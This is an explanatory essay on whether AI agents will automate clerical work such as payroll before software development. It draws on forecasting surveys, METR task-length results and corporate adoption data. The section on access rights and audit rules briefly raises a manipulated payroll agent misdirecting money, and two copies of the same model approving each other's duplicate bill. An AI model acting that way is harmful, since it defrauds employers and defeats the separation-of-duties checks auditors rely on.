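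The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates still from a larger panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) in 2047.

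Those dates are weak evidence of whether clerks or developers will be automated first. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of their field on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever occupation is hardest to automate. AI could pass the test for payroll clerks and programmers decades earlier. But the definition also allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, and employers would have no financial reason to replace clerks at that price.

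The panel probably also underestimated how fast AI would progress. It made its forecasts before METR studied Anthropic. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. Task length was measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

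### What holds offices back

CrewAI, which sells software for building AI agents, surveyed 500 senior executives and found that their main concerns about expanding the use of agents were security, integration with other systems, and reliability (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, business adviser Neely (2026) argues that the constraint is now approval chains, procurement rules and risk policies, and rarely AI's capability. Neely says some of these exist for good reasons, while others are habits presented as compliance requirements.

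Of the obstacles to automating office work, old software seems the one AI is most likely to remove. A payroll program from 2009 may have no way for other software to connect to it. But AI agents can now operate a program through its screens, as a clerk does, and cheaper programming makes a custom connection easier to afford.

Access rights are harder. An agent that runs payroll needs permission to change what people are paid, and a confused or manipulated agent could use it to send money to the wrong account. The consulting firm Deloitte advises companies to base approval and monitoring on whether an AI system can recommend, execute or decide. The freight company might let an agent prepare the payroll but not release the money. That would save most of Ruth's time, but the company would still need someone in her job.

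Audit rules often require one person to enter a payment and another to approve it, to prevent fraud and catch mistakes. An agent that does both would break the rule. Two agents might comply on paper, but if they were copies of the same model, the second could easily approve a duplicate bill that the first had entered. Auditors would have to decide whether two copies satisfy the rule.

The company also remains responsible for its payroll taxes and its employees' wages, whoever or whatever calculates them. Firms have used payroll software for decades, so this responsibility doesn't prevent automation, but it gives them a reason to keep somebody who can explain the figures to a tax inspector.

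Buying an agent can take longer than setting it up. A large company may need a security review, a contract and a place in next year's budget before anyone can use it, even if the agent is inexpensive.

Developers face some of these rules too, but they can try an agent on a copy of their project right away. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the McKinsey survey, concluded that the limiting factor is increasingly an organization's "ability to absorb change." McKinsey has a financial interest in that conclusion because it sells advice on managing change, but the survey's results on job cuts support it.

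### Where firms have put AI agents

Surveys disagree about which departments are ahead. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists the McKinsey figures by department. Zapier, which sells automation software, asked large companies a looser question: which departments had deployed agents at all.

| Department | Agents in use at scale (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Any agents deployed (Zapier) |
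|---|---|---|
| IT | 12% | |
| Software engineering | 10% | 35% |
| Customer support or service operations | 9% | 49% |
| Operations | | 47% |
| Human resources | 7% | |
| Finance | 5% | 24% |

Customer support is well ahead of engineering in Zapier's survey and about level with it in McKinsey's. Both surveys could be right if many companies have tried a support agent but few have expanded it. Finance, which includes much of bookkeeping and payroll, trails in both surveys.

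The McKinsey figure for software engineering may be too low. About two in ten respondents said their organizations were using software coding agents at scale, but only half as many said their software engineering departments were using agents at scale. Some respondents may not think of a coding tool as an agent.

Large organizations are also adopting agents faster than smaller ones. The share using agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, and stayed at 22 percent among the rest. Automation may therefore reach a clerk at a freight company with a few hundred employees later than one at a bank.

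Job cuts have lagged behind expectations. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organizations' workforces within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had. Now 39 percent expect cuts in the coming year, most often in service operations and supply chain management, as in 2025.

### Who loses jobs first on each view

If programming simply keeps getting cheaper, clerks should lose jobs before developers. Companies would automate hundreds of small tasks like Ruth's waiting-time calculations, and developers would build and maintain many of the programs. Customer support would probably be automated first, since many firms already use AI agents for it, followed by payroll and bookkeeping. Developer hiring outside the technology industry should hold up while clerical employment falls.

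If Patel and the AI Futures Project are right, AI would be able to do software work first and clerical and managerial work perhaps a year later. Most employers couldn't act in so short a time. A company that needs nine months to approve a new supplier could still be reviewing its first coding agent when AI bookkeeping became available. The order of job losses would depend mostly on how fast each employer moves. Software companies move fast, so their developers could lose their jobs before clerks at hospitals and small firms, even though the clerks' work had become just as easy to automate.

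If Kapoor and colleagues or Erdil are right, AI will do part of most office jobs for many years. Job losses would then depend on how much demand for each kind of work grows as it gets cheaper, and on how quickly each office can change its systems and rules. The job market would look much as it does in 2026, with clerical jobs shrinking and software jobs growing slowly.

None of these forecasts gives a reason to expect management to be automated before software development. On the fast view, AI would learn to manage at about the same time as it learned everything else. On the slow view, people would have to redesign the work, negotiate with the auditors and persuade the payroll office to trust the new system, and managers would do most of that.
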